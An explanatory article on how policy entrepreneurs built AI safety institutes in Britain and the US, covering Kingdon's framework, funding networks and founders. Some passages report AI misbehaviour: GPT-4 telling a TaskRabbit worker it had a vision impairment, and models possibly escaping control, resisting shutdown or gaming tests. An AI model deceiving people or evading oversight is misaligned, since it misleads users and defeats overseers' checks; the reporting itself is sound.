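# Policy entrepreneurs and the building of AI safety institutions in governments and AI companies

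## What is a policy entrepreneur, and which AI institutions are in question?

A policy entrepreneur is someone who invests time, reputation or money in getting a particular policy or institution adopted, whatever post they hold. Since 2023, policy entrepreneurs have helped create new institutions for AI safety. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and study their risks, usually without the power to regulate. The companies that build those systems have written their own safety rules, and some have let outsiders test their models. Most of the people who pushed for these arrangements had no authority to impose them.

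The two most important public bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK body began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The US body also began in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The main AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

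### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the idea of the policy entrepreneur in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues get the US government's attention. His entrepreneurs could work anywhere, including in elected office, government departments, pressure groups and research organisations. They were all willing to invest their own resources in the hope of a later return, which could be a job, credit, or seeing a policy they believed in become law.

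Kingdon's account of policymaking helps explain why a government would need policy entrepreneurs. He thought the textbook sequence, in which officials notice a problem, compare the possible remedies and pick the best one, described very little of what he saw. His framework, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, deals with policymaking under ambiguity, meaning that people can think about the same problem in more than one way. It divides policymaking into three streams of activity that run more or less independently. Schiff (2023) sets out what each stream contains in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*.

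In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem. Many bad conditions persist for years without anyone in office treating them as their responsibility. Then a disaster or scandal (a "focusing event"), a change in a statistic, or the visible failure of an existing programme draws attention to one of them, and someone persuades officials that the government must act.

In the proposal stream, which Kingdon called the policy stream, loose networks of specialists propose, criticise and rework ideas. Most ideas don't survive this process. Those that do tend to look technically workable and affordable, and they fit the values of the people who would have to adopt them.

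The politics stream consists of the public mood, the activity of interest groups and the make-up of the current government. A good proposal for a recognised problem can still fail because the party in office opposes it.

A policy window is the short period when all three line up. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the solution often has to exist before the problem gets attention. Attention shifts from one problem to the next, usually too quickly for anyone to design a solution from scratch, and most windows close unused. The entrepreneur's job is to have a proposal ready and then connect it to the problem in the news and to a politician with a reason to act, a step Kingdon calls coupling.

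Cairney and Jones (2016) point out in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that Kingdon drew his evidence from US health and transport policy. The creation of health maintenance organizations is an example from health policy. By 1970 the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the federal programmes for the elderly and the poor, was climbing fast, and the Nixon administration wanted a health initiative. Prepaid group medicine, in which members pay a fixed fee to one organisation that provides their care, had existed for decades. Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota physician, took the idea to federal health officials under a new name, the "health maintenance organization". Nixon endorsed it in 1971, and Congress passed a law to support such organisations in 1973. Ellwood had invented rather little, but he had a worked-out proposal ready when officials were looking for one.

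A proposal that reaches the agenda still has to be adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats these as separate hurdles. One consequence it lists of managing an agenda badly is that policy windows close before there is enough evidence for workable solutions. This was a real danger for AI testing, because the science of measuring AI systems was young when politicians first took an interest.

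Policy entrepreneurs may deserve less credit than the name suggests. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for the big wave, and Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* concludes that the environment may matter more than the person. It adds that entrepreneurs also need luck, and notes that Kingdon was describing a large political system, where different people work in different streams. In a small system, a single well-placed person may be able to help create an opportunity as well as use it. *Transnational Policy Entrepreneurs and the Cultivation of Influence* (Stone, 2019) warns that the literature's focus on individuals can make the entrepreneur look too "heroic". This warning applies with some force to AI, where few people are involved and many of them have published their own accounts of events. Hindsight is also a problem, because a policy window is much easier to identify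 after someone has used it.

### Lobbyists, advisers and officials

A policy entrepreneur picks a proposal and stays with it, often at some personal sacrifice. A lobbyist supports whichever proposals serve a client's interest, and spends much of the time stopping or softening other people's. An expert adviser answers a decision-maker's questions, and has done the job once a sound answer is delivered, whether or not anyone acts on it. An official who carries out a decision may work just as hard as an entrepreneur, hiring the staff and finding the building, but someone else has already won the argument over whether the institution should exist.

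In practice these roles overlap. An adviser who steers a minister towards one question rather than another is already shaping the agenda. When a government announces "an institute", officials often still have to decide whether it will test models or write reports, and whoever decides that is acting as a policy entrepreneur. Companies can also combine roles. In June 2026 Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that OpenAI had talked to administration officials about the importance of CAISI and of preserving its power. This was lobbying by any ordinary definition, but it also supported a public institution that tests OpenAI's own products. The company may have been acting both in its own interest and in support of the institution, since it could well prefer a familiar civilian tester to an unfamiliar one from the security agencies.

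People also change roles. The AI Security Institute's staff page lists as director Henry de Zoete, who used to be the prime minister's AI adviser, and as vice-chair Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI before holding the same advisory post. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, came from technology investing. So "policy entrepreneur" works better as a description of what someone did during a particular period than as a job title.

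### Formal authority

Formal authority is a legal or organisational right to make a decision or to compel others to obey it. A minister who can sign an order has it, as does a chief executive who can cancel a product launch. People in at least four different kinds of position lack such authority.

The outside campaigner is the obvious case. Campaigners can publish, petition and persuade, and an official who ignores them breaks no rule.

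An adviser who sees a minister every day can influence decisions without having the authority to sign them. In 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department formally decided to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the decision was really the result of a contest among people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, a former White House AI "czar", and several business leaders. The commerce secretary apparently had less influence than some of the others.

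The head of a government institute can hire staff and choose which models to study, but can have little authority outside the institute. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, the US institute. The job also offers little protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out a new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, yet Transformer judged it more influential within its own government than CAISI is in the US, so the lack of legal power cannot fully explain the difference between them.

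The fourth position is a safety employee in an AI company. This employee can test a model, find something alarming and write a memo arguing against release, but an executive makes the decision. A company can write a right to halt launches into its internal rules for safety staff, and can usually remove it by changing those rules.

### What the testers do

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. A model that qualified in 2023 would be far behind the frontier in 2026, so an institution that tests frontier models has to keep getting access to new ones.

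An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards work. To measure hacking ability, for instance, testers might give a model a series of computer systems to break into, each harder than the last, and record how far it gets. The AI Security Institute researches cyber misuse and safeguards. It also studies whether models behave as their makers intended, whether they could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them, and how much they could influence people's views.

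Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which people play the attacker. The name comes from military exercises, where a "red team" plays the enemy. Red-teamers try to persuade or trick a model into doing things it should refuse, changing tactics as they go. Unlike a fixed set of tasks, which gives a score that testers can compare across models, red-teaming produces a list of vulnerabilities. An empty list is weak evidence of safety, because a more skilled or patient team might have found something.

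Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its public release, when the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back before millions of people are using it. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It added that developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what the model can do, and so what an attacker would get if the safeguards failed. If a model refuses to help design a weapon, the tester learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could have helped.

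The May agreements brought every major US frontier developer into pre-release testing, but participation is voluntary and each company decides what to do with the results. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) noted that the centre itself lacked permanent legal standing. No act of Congress fixed its existence or powers. In August the White House said that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders could not tell what passing such a test would mean.

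Government institutes are one of four kinds of body that do or oversee this work. The table shows the usual pattern, though arrangements vary.

| Kind of body | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Ministers or senior officials | The taxpayer | Usually nothing; companies grant access by agreement |
| Independent evaluator (a non-governmental organisation that tests systems it did not build) | Its own board | Donors and grants, sometimes fees from companies | Only what its contract with a company allows |
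| Company safety team | The company's executives | The company | Nothing, unless internal rules give it a say over release |
| Company safety board | The company's directors, or a trust set up under its founding documents | The company | Whatever the company's own rules grant, which can include delaying a release |

The payment column matters for independence because a body funded by the industry it checks may come to serve that industry, which is known as capture. Public funding removes one cause of capture. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, almost six times CAISI's, according to Transformer. But even a well-funded public tester relies on companies to keep providing their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

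### American AI policy before the institutes

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, applied Kingdon's streams to US federal AI policy from 2016 to 2020, before these bodies existed. He wanted to know whether the government thought about AI in the traditional terms of innovation policy (growth, competition, expert control) or in newer terms that put social goals and public participation first. He took the AI policy documents that the government had collected on AI.gov for those years and dropped one duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. In the remaining 63, he labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs across some 2,300 pages by the problems, solutions, events and groups of people they mentioned.

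Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as the 59 that discussed innovation. But innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents, and ethics in 12. Schiff found that ethical language was concentrated in introductions and mission statements and grew sparser as the documents moved toward recommendations. Even safety and privacy tended to appear as means to an end, such as getting the public to accept AI products.

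The problem stream was lopsided too. Nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events in the documents concerned matters such as technical advances, economic adoption and military rivalry. The documents rarely mentioned scandals over biased facial recognition or crashes of self-driving cars, although newspapers had covered both heavily. They also rarely mentioned the public warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Members of the public appeared in 46 documents, but only 24 proposed any concrete way of engaging them.

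Schiff draws two explanations from Kingdon's framework. Some ideas, such as redistributing wealth or regulating AI strictly as a precaution, may have been too far from what American policymakers would accept. Others lacked a workable method. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, reported broad agreement that ethical considerations must shape AI standards, but conceded that "it is not clear how that should be done". The agency later housed the US AI Safety Institute.

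Schiff states most of the study's limits himself. He did all the labelling alone, so nobody could check whether a second reader would have agreed. The documents come almost entirely from the executive branch and leave out hearings, lobbying and private meetings. This omission matters for studying entrepreneurs because a finished strategy document rarely records who persuaded whom. Schiff lists a shortage of skilled entrepreneurs among the possible reasons for the pattern, but he could not test this with his method.

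Still, the findings are consistent with concern about AI having appeared in official documents well before any detailed plan for acting on it. Of the proposals in Schiff's material, those for risk assessment and technical standards come closest to the institutes' later work. He concluded that the policy window was still open, and that entrepreneurs who could turn their social and ethical concerns into concrete policy might find officials willing to listen.

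## Who argued for public testing of AI before the institutes existed, and who paid for the work?

Schiff found few detailed plans in American AI policy up to 2020. Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published one in 2021. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* proposed that governments build their own permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

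Governments already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but to learn about AI they tended to convene experts as the need arose. Whittlestone and Clark thought this was too slow. They wanted officials to test AI systems already on sale and to follow research by tracking publications, scores on standard tests and the computing power that went into new models. Officials would repeat these measurements over time to spot sudden changes early.

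Whittlestone and Clark's main example was discrimination in facial analysis. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its product in response. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously because companies keep changing their products.

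Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should do much of this work in-house. Contractors could help, but public employees would learn to analyse the technology and could then advise the rest of government. They also saw a danger of capture. The European Union had just proposed a law requiring checks on high-risk AI systems, and companies might end up assessing their own systems unless governments took an active part in setting the standards. They predicted that governments that did nothing would be surprised by new systems and legislate in a hurry.

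They also saw that their idea could fail if a government created a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions. They therefore recommended small pilot projects, each tied to an existing need in some part of government. One example was a competition to find vulnerabilities in widely used computer vision systems.

The institutes that followed had in-house experts and were supposed to give early warning, much as the plan proposed. But Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test only what an ordinary customer could buy, and said in a footnote that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information. Their plan therefore did not include pre-deployment access, which became central to the institutes' work.

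### Anthropic's request to Congress

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Anthropic sought government funding for part of this idea. The US Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, had its budget hearing on 18 April. AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards* reported that the department wanted $1.6 billion for NIST, including just under $40 million for AI. Two days after the hearing, Anthropic published *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), a post asking Congress to spend more.

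In the accompanying memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), Anthropic proposed giving NIST $15 million and 22 posts more than in the 2023 financial year, which would double the number of people working on AI at the agency. NIST itself had asked for an extra $5 million and about 11 posts, and had last received its full request in the 2020 budget round. Anthropic suggested that NIST could use the extra money to check whether existing AI tests were scientifically valid, design better ones and run a voluntary testbed for language models, where developers could catch risks before release. This would follow the example of NIST's facial recognition testing. The memo cited Whittlestone and Clark's paper as evidence that the government's ability to assess AI had fallen behind.

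While others called for a new federal regulator, multinational rules or a pause in AI development, Anthropic described its own idea as "shovel ready". Clark told VentureBeat in *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, "Here's a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild." In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was designed to survive. It was cheap and used an existing agency, and the memo named the congressional subcommittees that controlled the money. Anthropic based its case on public trust, American competitiveness and a rising number of AI incidents, and the memo never mentioned extinction. A member of Congress could therefore accept the case without holding unusual beliefs about the future of AI.

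The proposal also suited Anthropic. The testbed would be voluntary for developers, and the company expected public testing to create a market for certified systems. But the company was also asking the government to get better at finding faults in Anthropic's own products.

### Tests for extreme risks

Access to models before release, which had been missing, was a large part of *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023). The paper started from the fact that AI models acquire abilities their developers neither intended nor foresaw. A developer could produce a model that is good at hacking or deception without trying to, so someone has to look for such abilities, ideally before the public can use the model.

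The paper describes two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The paper lists nine capabilities to test for, including cyber-attack, manipulation, help with acquiring weapons, and the ability to escape and spread to other computers. Alignment evaluations test whether the model would tend to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down. Shevlane and colleagues linked the two by suggesting that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it misbehaved. Developers would then need strong evidence about its safeguards and behaviour before releasing it.

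Testing would begin on smaller versions, which might give early warning, before a large model was built. It would continue during training, before release and afterwards. The developer would do some of the testing, and outside researchers and independent auditors would do the rest. Industry standards or regulation could guarantee these outsiders a minimum period of access before release. The advice to governments was to track dangerous capabilities, pay for outside testing, require external audits of highly capable models and write the tests into regulation. The British and American institutes later took on much of the testing role, but developers were not required to take part.

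Thirteen of the 21 authors worked for AI companies: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Clark, at Anthropic. The others included Whittlestone, by then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. The rest came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Quebec institute Mila and four universities. Companies were therefore helping to define the tests that governments would later run on their models. Doing this well without them would have been hard, because they had the most advanced models and much of the expertise.

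Shevlane and colleagues made the most detailed case for testing, but they warned that testing alone would not be enough. A model may have abilities that nobody yet knows how to bring out. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better on some tasks when it worked through a problem in steps. A model might also recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. Developers could train models to pass, as Volkswagen had rigged its cars to pass emissions tests, and a good result could create false confidence.

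### How extinction risk reached politicians

These papers gave governments something to do, but getting prime ministers to see AI as an urgent problem took a different kind of writing. The best-known British example was Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published in April 2023. Hogarth told readers that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic. He argued that a handful of companies were racing to build machines that might escape human control, without democratic oversight or a proven way to make them safe. His own research had found that fewer than 100 people were working on AI alignment across the leading laboratories in 2021.

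One of his examples came from an evaluation. During the Alignment Research Center's safety tests before GPT-4's release, the model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Besides measuring a model, an evaluation can produce a story like this one, which a policymaker who would never read a table of test scores could understand at once. Shevlane and colleagues recommended "educational demonstrations" for this purpose.

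Hogarth wanted governments to question AI executives under oath, regulate access to the most advanced hardware, and eventually turn the leading companies into something like Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts would work on the most powerful systems only in a sealed, highly secure facility, and work on them anywhere else would be illegal. He did not propose a testing institute. Two months after his essay appeared, the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce, which had a far more modest job. The essay had made the problem vivid, but the institution that followed owed more to the proposals for measurement and evaluation.

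On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader from Meta signed.

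This statement probably strengthened a shift that private conversations and earlier warnings had begun, rather than putting extinction on the political agenda itself. Six days earlier, on 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The government had already committed £100 million to its taskforce.

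The statement made the subject easier for politicians to raise in public, because they could now quote hundreds of experts. Warning of human extinction on their own authority might have sounded eccentric. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her State of the Union speech in September, where she also called for a global panel modelled on the UN's climate panel, according to ANSA (2023). Sunak read the statement out in October while announcing the British safety institute, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023).

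The two leaders used the same sentence to support different institutions. This fits Kingdon's view that problems and solutions develop separately, because the statement named a danger without specifying a remedy. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, urged the world to "set up institutions" but did not say which ones.

### When experts persuade

The political scientist Peter Haas had described in 1992 how experts can influence policy in this way. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members agree about what causes what in their field, which values matter and what counts as good evidence, and they pursue a common policy. Governments rely on such groups when a subject is too technical for officials to judge alone. For example, nuclear scientists and strategists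 helped shape the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the same Cambridge centre as Whittlestone, asked whether AI researchers had become such a community. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), he reviewed campaigns between 2013 and 2019 on autonomous weapons, on AI ethics and safety, and inside technology companies. He compared them with two sets of conditions from earlier scholarship, those under which expert communities persuade governments and those under which workers win concessions from employers.

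According to the first list, experts are more likely to succeed when the issue is uncertain and prominent, they have access to decision-makers, and good data exist. They also do better if they get involved early, while the debate is still technical, and are more united than their opponents. Belfield judged that AI researchers met most of these conditions. They had helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda of a UN arms-control forum, though they hadn't obtained a ban.

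AI workers had bargaining power because companies were competing for a small number of specialists, so staff who threatened to leave were a serious problem. Belfield cited a small survey of British technology workers in which 16 per cent of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers generally. In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Protests at several companies over contracts with the US immigration agencies were less clearly successful.

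He concluded that success had depended on a shared culture and scarce skills, and that both advantages might weaken. More graduates would make each employee easier to replace, and people in a larger field might agree on less. He also expected the "window of influence" to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed.

This explanation is plausible, but Belfield chose a few illustrative cases and judged for himself how well each condition applied. His method can't show that cohesion caused the successes, because he didn't systematically compare them with similar campaigns by less united groups. He also belonged to the community he was studying.

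His conditions help to explain what happened in 2023, when the issue was new and prominent, the debate was at an early stage and the experts had access to prime ministers. But the experts were far from united on the risk of extinction. Hogarth's essay describes Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, mocking an open letter that called for a pause. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind Gender Shades, dismissed talk of existentially dangerous AI as hype that helped companies attract money. Testing needed less agreement, because people worried about bias, hackers or the end of humanity could all want a government that knew what AI systems did. This may be one reason testing advanced when more ambitious ideas did not.

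### Fellowships and philanthropic money

Advocates of public testing also needed people inside government who understood the idea, but few officials or congressional staff knew much about advanced AI in the early 2020s, and the civil service could not match AI companies' salaries. Philanthropists filled part of this gap by funding research institutes and fellowships that covered specialists' salaries while they worked in government offices or think tanks.

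The largest of these funders was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. Part of the movement gives high priority to preventing human extinction. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington. The center's first director, Jason Matheny, moved to a White House post in 2021 and then became head of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank with long-standing links to the US government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. It had also given more than $5 million to the Center for AI Safety in the year before the extinction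 statement.

Open Philanthropy's best-known placement scheme was the fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started in 2022. By October 2023, Politico reported, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A congressional office may have only one or two people following technology policy, so a single well-informed fellow can matter a good deal.

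Interest in this route has grown. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists announced the AI safety fellows for its Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, which borrows Kingdon's term. The fellowship received more than 3,700 applications, according to the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, though that number is a poor guide to how much influence the fellows will have.

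### The argument over one funder's influence

An October 2023 Politico article by Brendan Bordelon made these fellowships controversial. Critics told him that one billionaire-backed network was steering Congress towards speculative future dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. They also pointed to ties between the funder, Open Philanthropy, and those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. In December Politico reported that RAND, which had received the new grants, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI.

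Experts in Britain made similar complaints. Computer Weekly reported that a panel at a Royal Society event in October said the emphasis on existential risk was drawing attention away from harms that were already happening. The outlet gave the example of the government's £100 million taskforce, which concentrated on systems that might threaten public safety and global security. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, raised a more basic objection in April 2023, warning that a policy built around auditing AI systems could entrench the technology industry's power and distract from structural remedies. That objection, if correct, would also apply to a public body that tests for bias.

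Defenders of the network had some good replies. Outside bodies had long paid for experts to work in Congress, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since 1973. Fellows cannot vote, and members of Congress can ignore their advice. As for crowding out, Hogarth argued that present and future harms overlapped and that governments should tackle both urgently. The extinction statement's press release also said it was crucial to address the harms AI was already causing.

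The proposals changed emphasis over time. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark used discrimination as their main example. "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks", which they wrote with others in 2023, noted that tests for racial and gender bias already existed and explicitly asked for a new class of tests to be added. But officials' time is limited, so adding new tests could still take attention away from the existing ones. In Britain, new public money for testing went mainly to the new class.

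The network was small. Clark co-wrote both the 2021 plan and the May 2023 paper, and promoted Anthropic's budget request. The 2021 plan's acknowledgements include Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, and Matt Clifford, who later helped organise Britain's AI summit. Jade Leung, who also co-wrote the May paper, had helped run a workshop on dangerous capabilities that February and later joined the leadership of the British institute. A funder trying to place its allies would produce a pattern like this, but so would a field in which only a few dozen people had worked on the subject before it became popular.

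Philanthropic funders paid for many of the people involved and helped to fund the organisation behind the extinction statement. Companies paid for much of the work on testing, since Anthropic wrote the budget request and Google DeepMind employed nearly half the people who wrote the May paper. Critics who looked only at Open Philanthropy may therefore have understated the industry's part. These grants and appointments determined who had the time, training and contacts to be useful when ministers began asking questions, but none of them proves that a funder dictated a decision.

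It is harder to establish whether the network crowded out work on discrimination, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without the network. Schiff's study gives some reason to doubt that it did in the United States, because federal documents were already neglecting biased facial recognition before politicians took up the risk of extinction.

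## Who built the British institute, and how?

The British government set aside money for an AI taskforce before it had a plan to test AI models for danger. Ministers announced the taskforce in March 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would invest in AI infrastructure and buy AI systems for public services, with the first pilot projects due within six months. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own "sovereign" AI capabilities. They also promised work on safety, largely so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to use it, but the announcement contained no plan to test companies' models before release.

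By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and its main job was testing companies' models. People who wanted a testing body could therefore change the purpose of an existing organisation, without having to win a new budget or persuade ministers to create one.

### From taskforce to institute in seven months

Ministers modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had ordered Covid vaccines for Britain in 2020 before anyone knew whether they would work. The venture capitalist Kate Bingham had run that unit and reported to the prime minister. The AI taskforce's chair would also report directly to the prime minister, and to the technology secretary. While ministers looked for a chair, Matt Clifford advised them on setting up the taskforce. Clifford had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA),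 a public body that funds ambitious science.

On 24 May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how he turned a polite conversation about the economy to the dangers of AI. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why the three had signed the extinction statement. The statement came out six days later, so either Sunak had seen it early or TIME's sources had confused two events.

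At the meeting, according to TIME, Sunak invited the executives to a summit on AI safety that Britain would host in November, and each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the executives. The taskforce and its £100 million already existed, so the meeting probably did more to change the taskforce's purpose than to create it, although the newspaper traces the institute's origin to the meeting.

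About three weeks later, Sunak announced at a London technology conference that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. Nobody had settled what this meant, and officials spent the following weeks bargaining over it.

Ian Hogarth was appointed chair on 18 June, two months after his essay in the Financial Times. By then the taskforce's priorities had shifted. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers still spoke of seizing opportunities, but they said safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit.

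In September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. A foundation model is any general-purpose model trained on a large amount of data, including smaller ones that a business might run itself. The new name referred only to the most capable models. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks at the frontier. Five days later Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had put national security risks first and that the opportunities would come afterwards, which he called "a sequencing challenge" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

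The summit, due to open at Bletchley Park on 1 November, gave the taskforce a deadline, and Hogarth counted down the weeks in public. The date helped him recruit, because researchers who joined at once might influence what governments agreed. It also gave him a reason to narrow the work. He told the Lords that people who try to do everything at once tend to do nothing. Sunak was bound by the date too, because hosting a summit on AI safety without a staffed taskforce would have embarrassed him.

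Sunak announced the institute in October and launched it at the summit. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) records that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley. They also agreed to an international review of the scientific evidence on AI risk. Eleven countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations. The new institute therefore had a job that other governments and the companies had publicly accepted, although the agreement didn't oblige any company to hand over a model.

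### What the founders could and couldn't order

Sunak was the institute's political sponsor and had more formal authority than anyone else involved. He could call a summit, fund the taskforce with public money and release staff from his own office. But he had no power to order an American company to submit a model for testing, so he had to ask for access in person.

Henry de Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biographical page, *Henry de Zoete*, credits him with leading Britain's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of the institute. He had been a special adviser in the Department for Education, sat on the Cabinet Office's board and founded a technology start-up, so he knew both Whitehall and the industry. He had influence over officials because he spoke for the prime minister.

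Clifford went from advising on the taskforce to being Sunak's joint representative for the summit, and he also became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. He could use these posts to coordinate the diplomacy with the technical work, but none of them allowed him to commit the government to anything by himself.

Hogarth's authority was narrower than the first announcements suggested. Ministers had promised him the same "delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce so he could decide quickly. But his first progress report explained that the taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, was responsible for its spending, and the Treasury applied its usual controls. Hogarth could set priorities, approach recruits and speak for the taskforce in public. He could also take problems straight to Sunak,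 which may have helped him more than the delegated authority.

Hogarth was unpaid and did the work on top of his job as an investor, so the taskforce needed someone to run it day to day. Sunak released Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who led his domestic private office, to be its director. Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and had led teams working on Brexit. He knew how to get decisions out of the civil service, which Hogarth said he was still learning to understand. Hogarth compared Ilott's energy to that of General Groves, the army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project.

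Nitarshan Rajkumar had arrived before either of them. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, recruited him in April 2023, and he paused his PhD to take the job. Hogarth told the Lords that Rajkumar was Donelan's special adviser, which in Whitehall usually means a political appointee. The institute later gave his title as the Secretary of State's AI Policy Advisor, which is probably more exact. When Hogarth joined, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth wrote that he had "materially influenced" the government's efforts on AI safety. This is praise from a colleague and doesn't identify a particular decision, but it is plausible because Donelan had no other technical expert in the department to challenge his advice.

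Later accounts credit different people with founding the institute. The New York Times calls Hogarth a co-founder, and The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* credits Clifford with building much of the machinery. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with "a leading role" in establishing it. These claims can all be true, because the three did different jobs. But several come from employers or colleagues, and none identifies who persuaded Sunak to turn an industrial project into a testing body.

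### How a government unit recruited AI researchers

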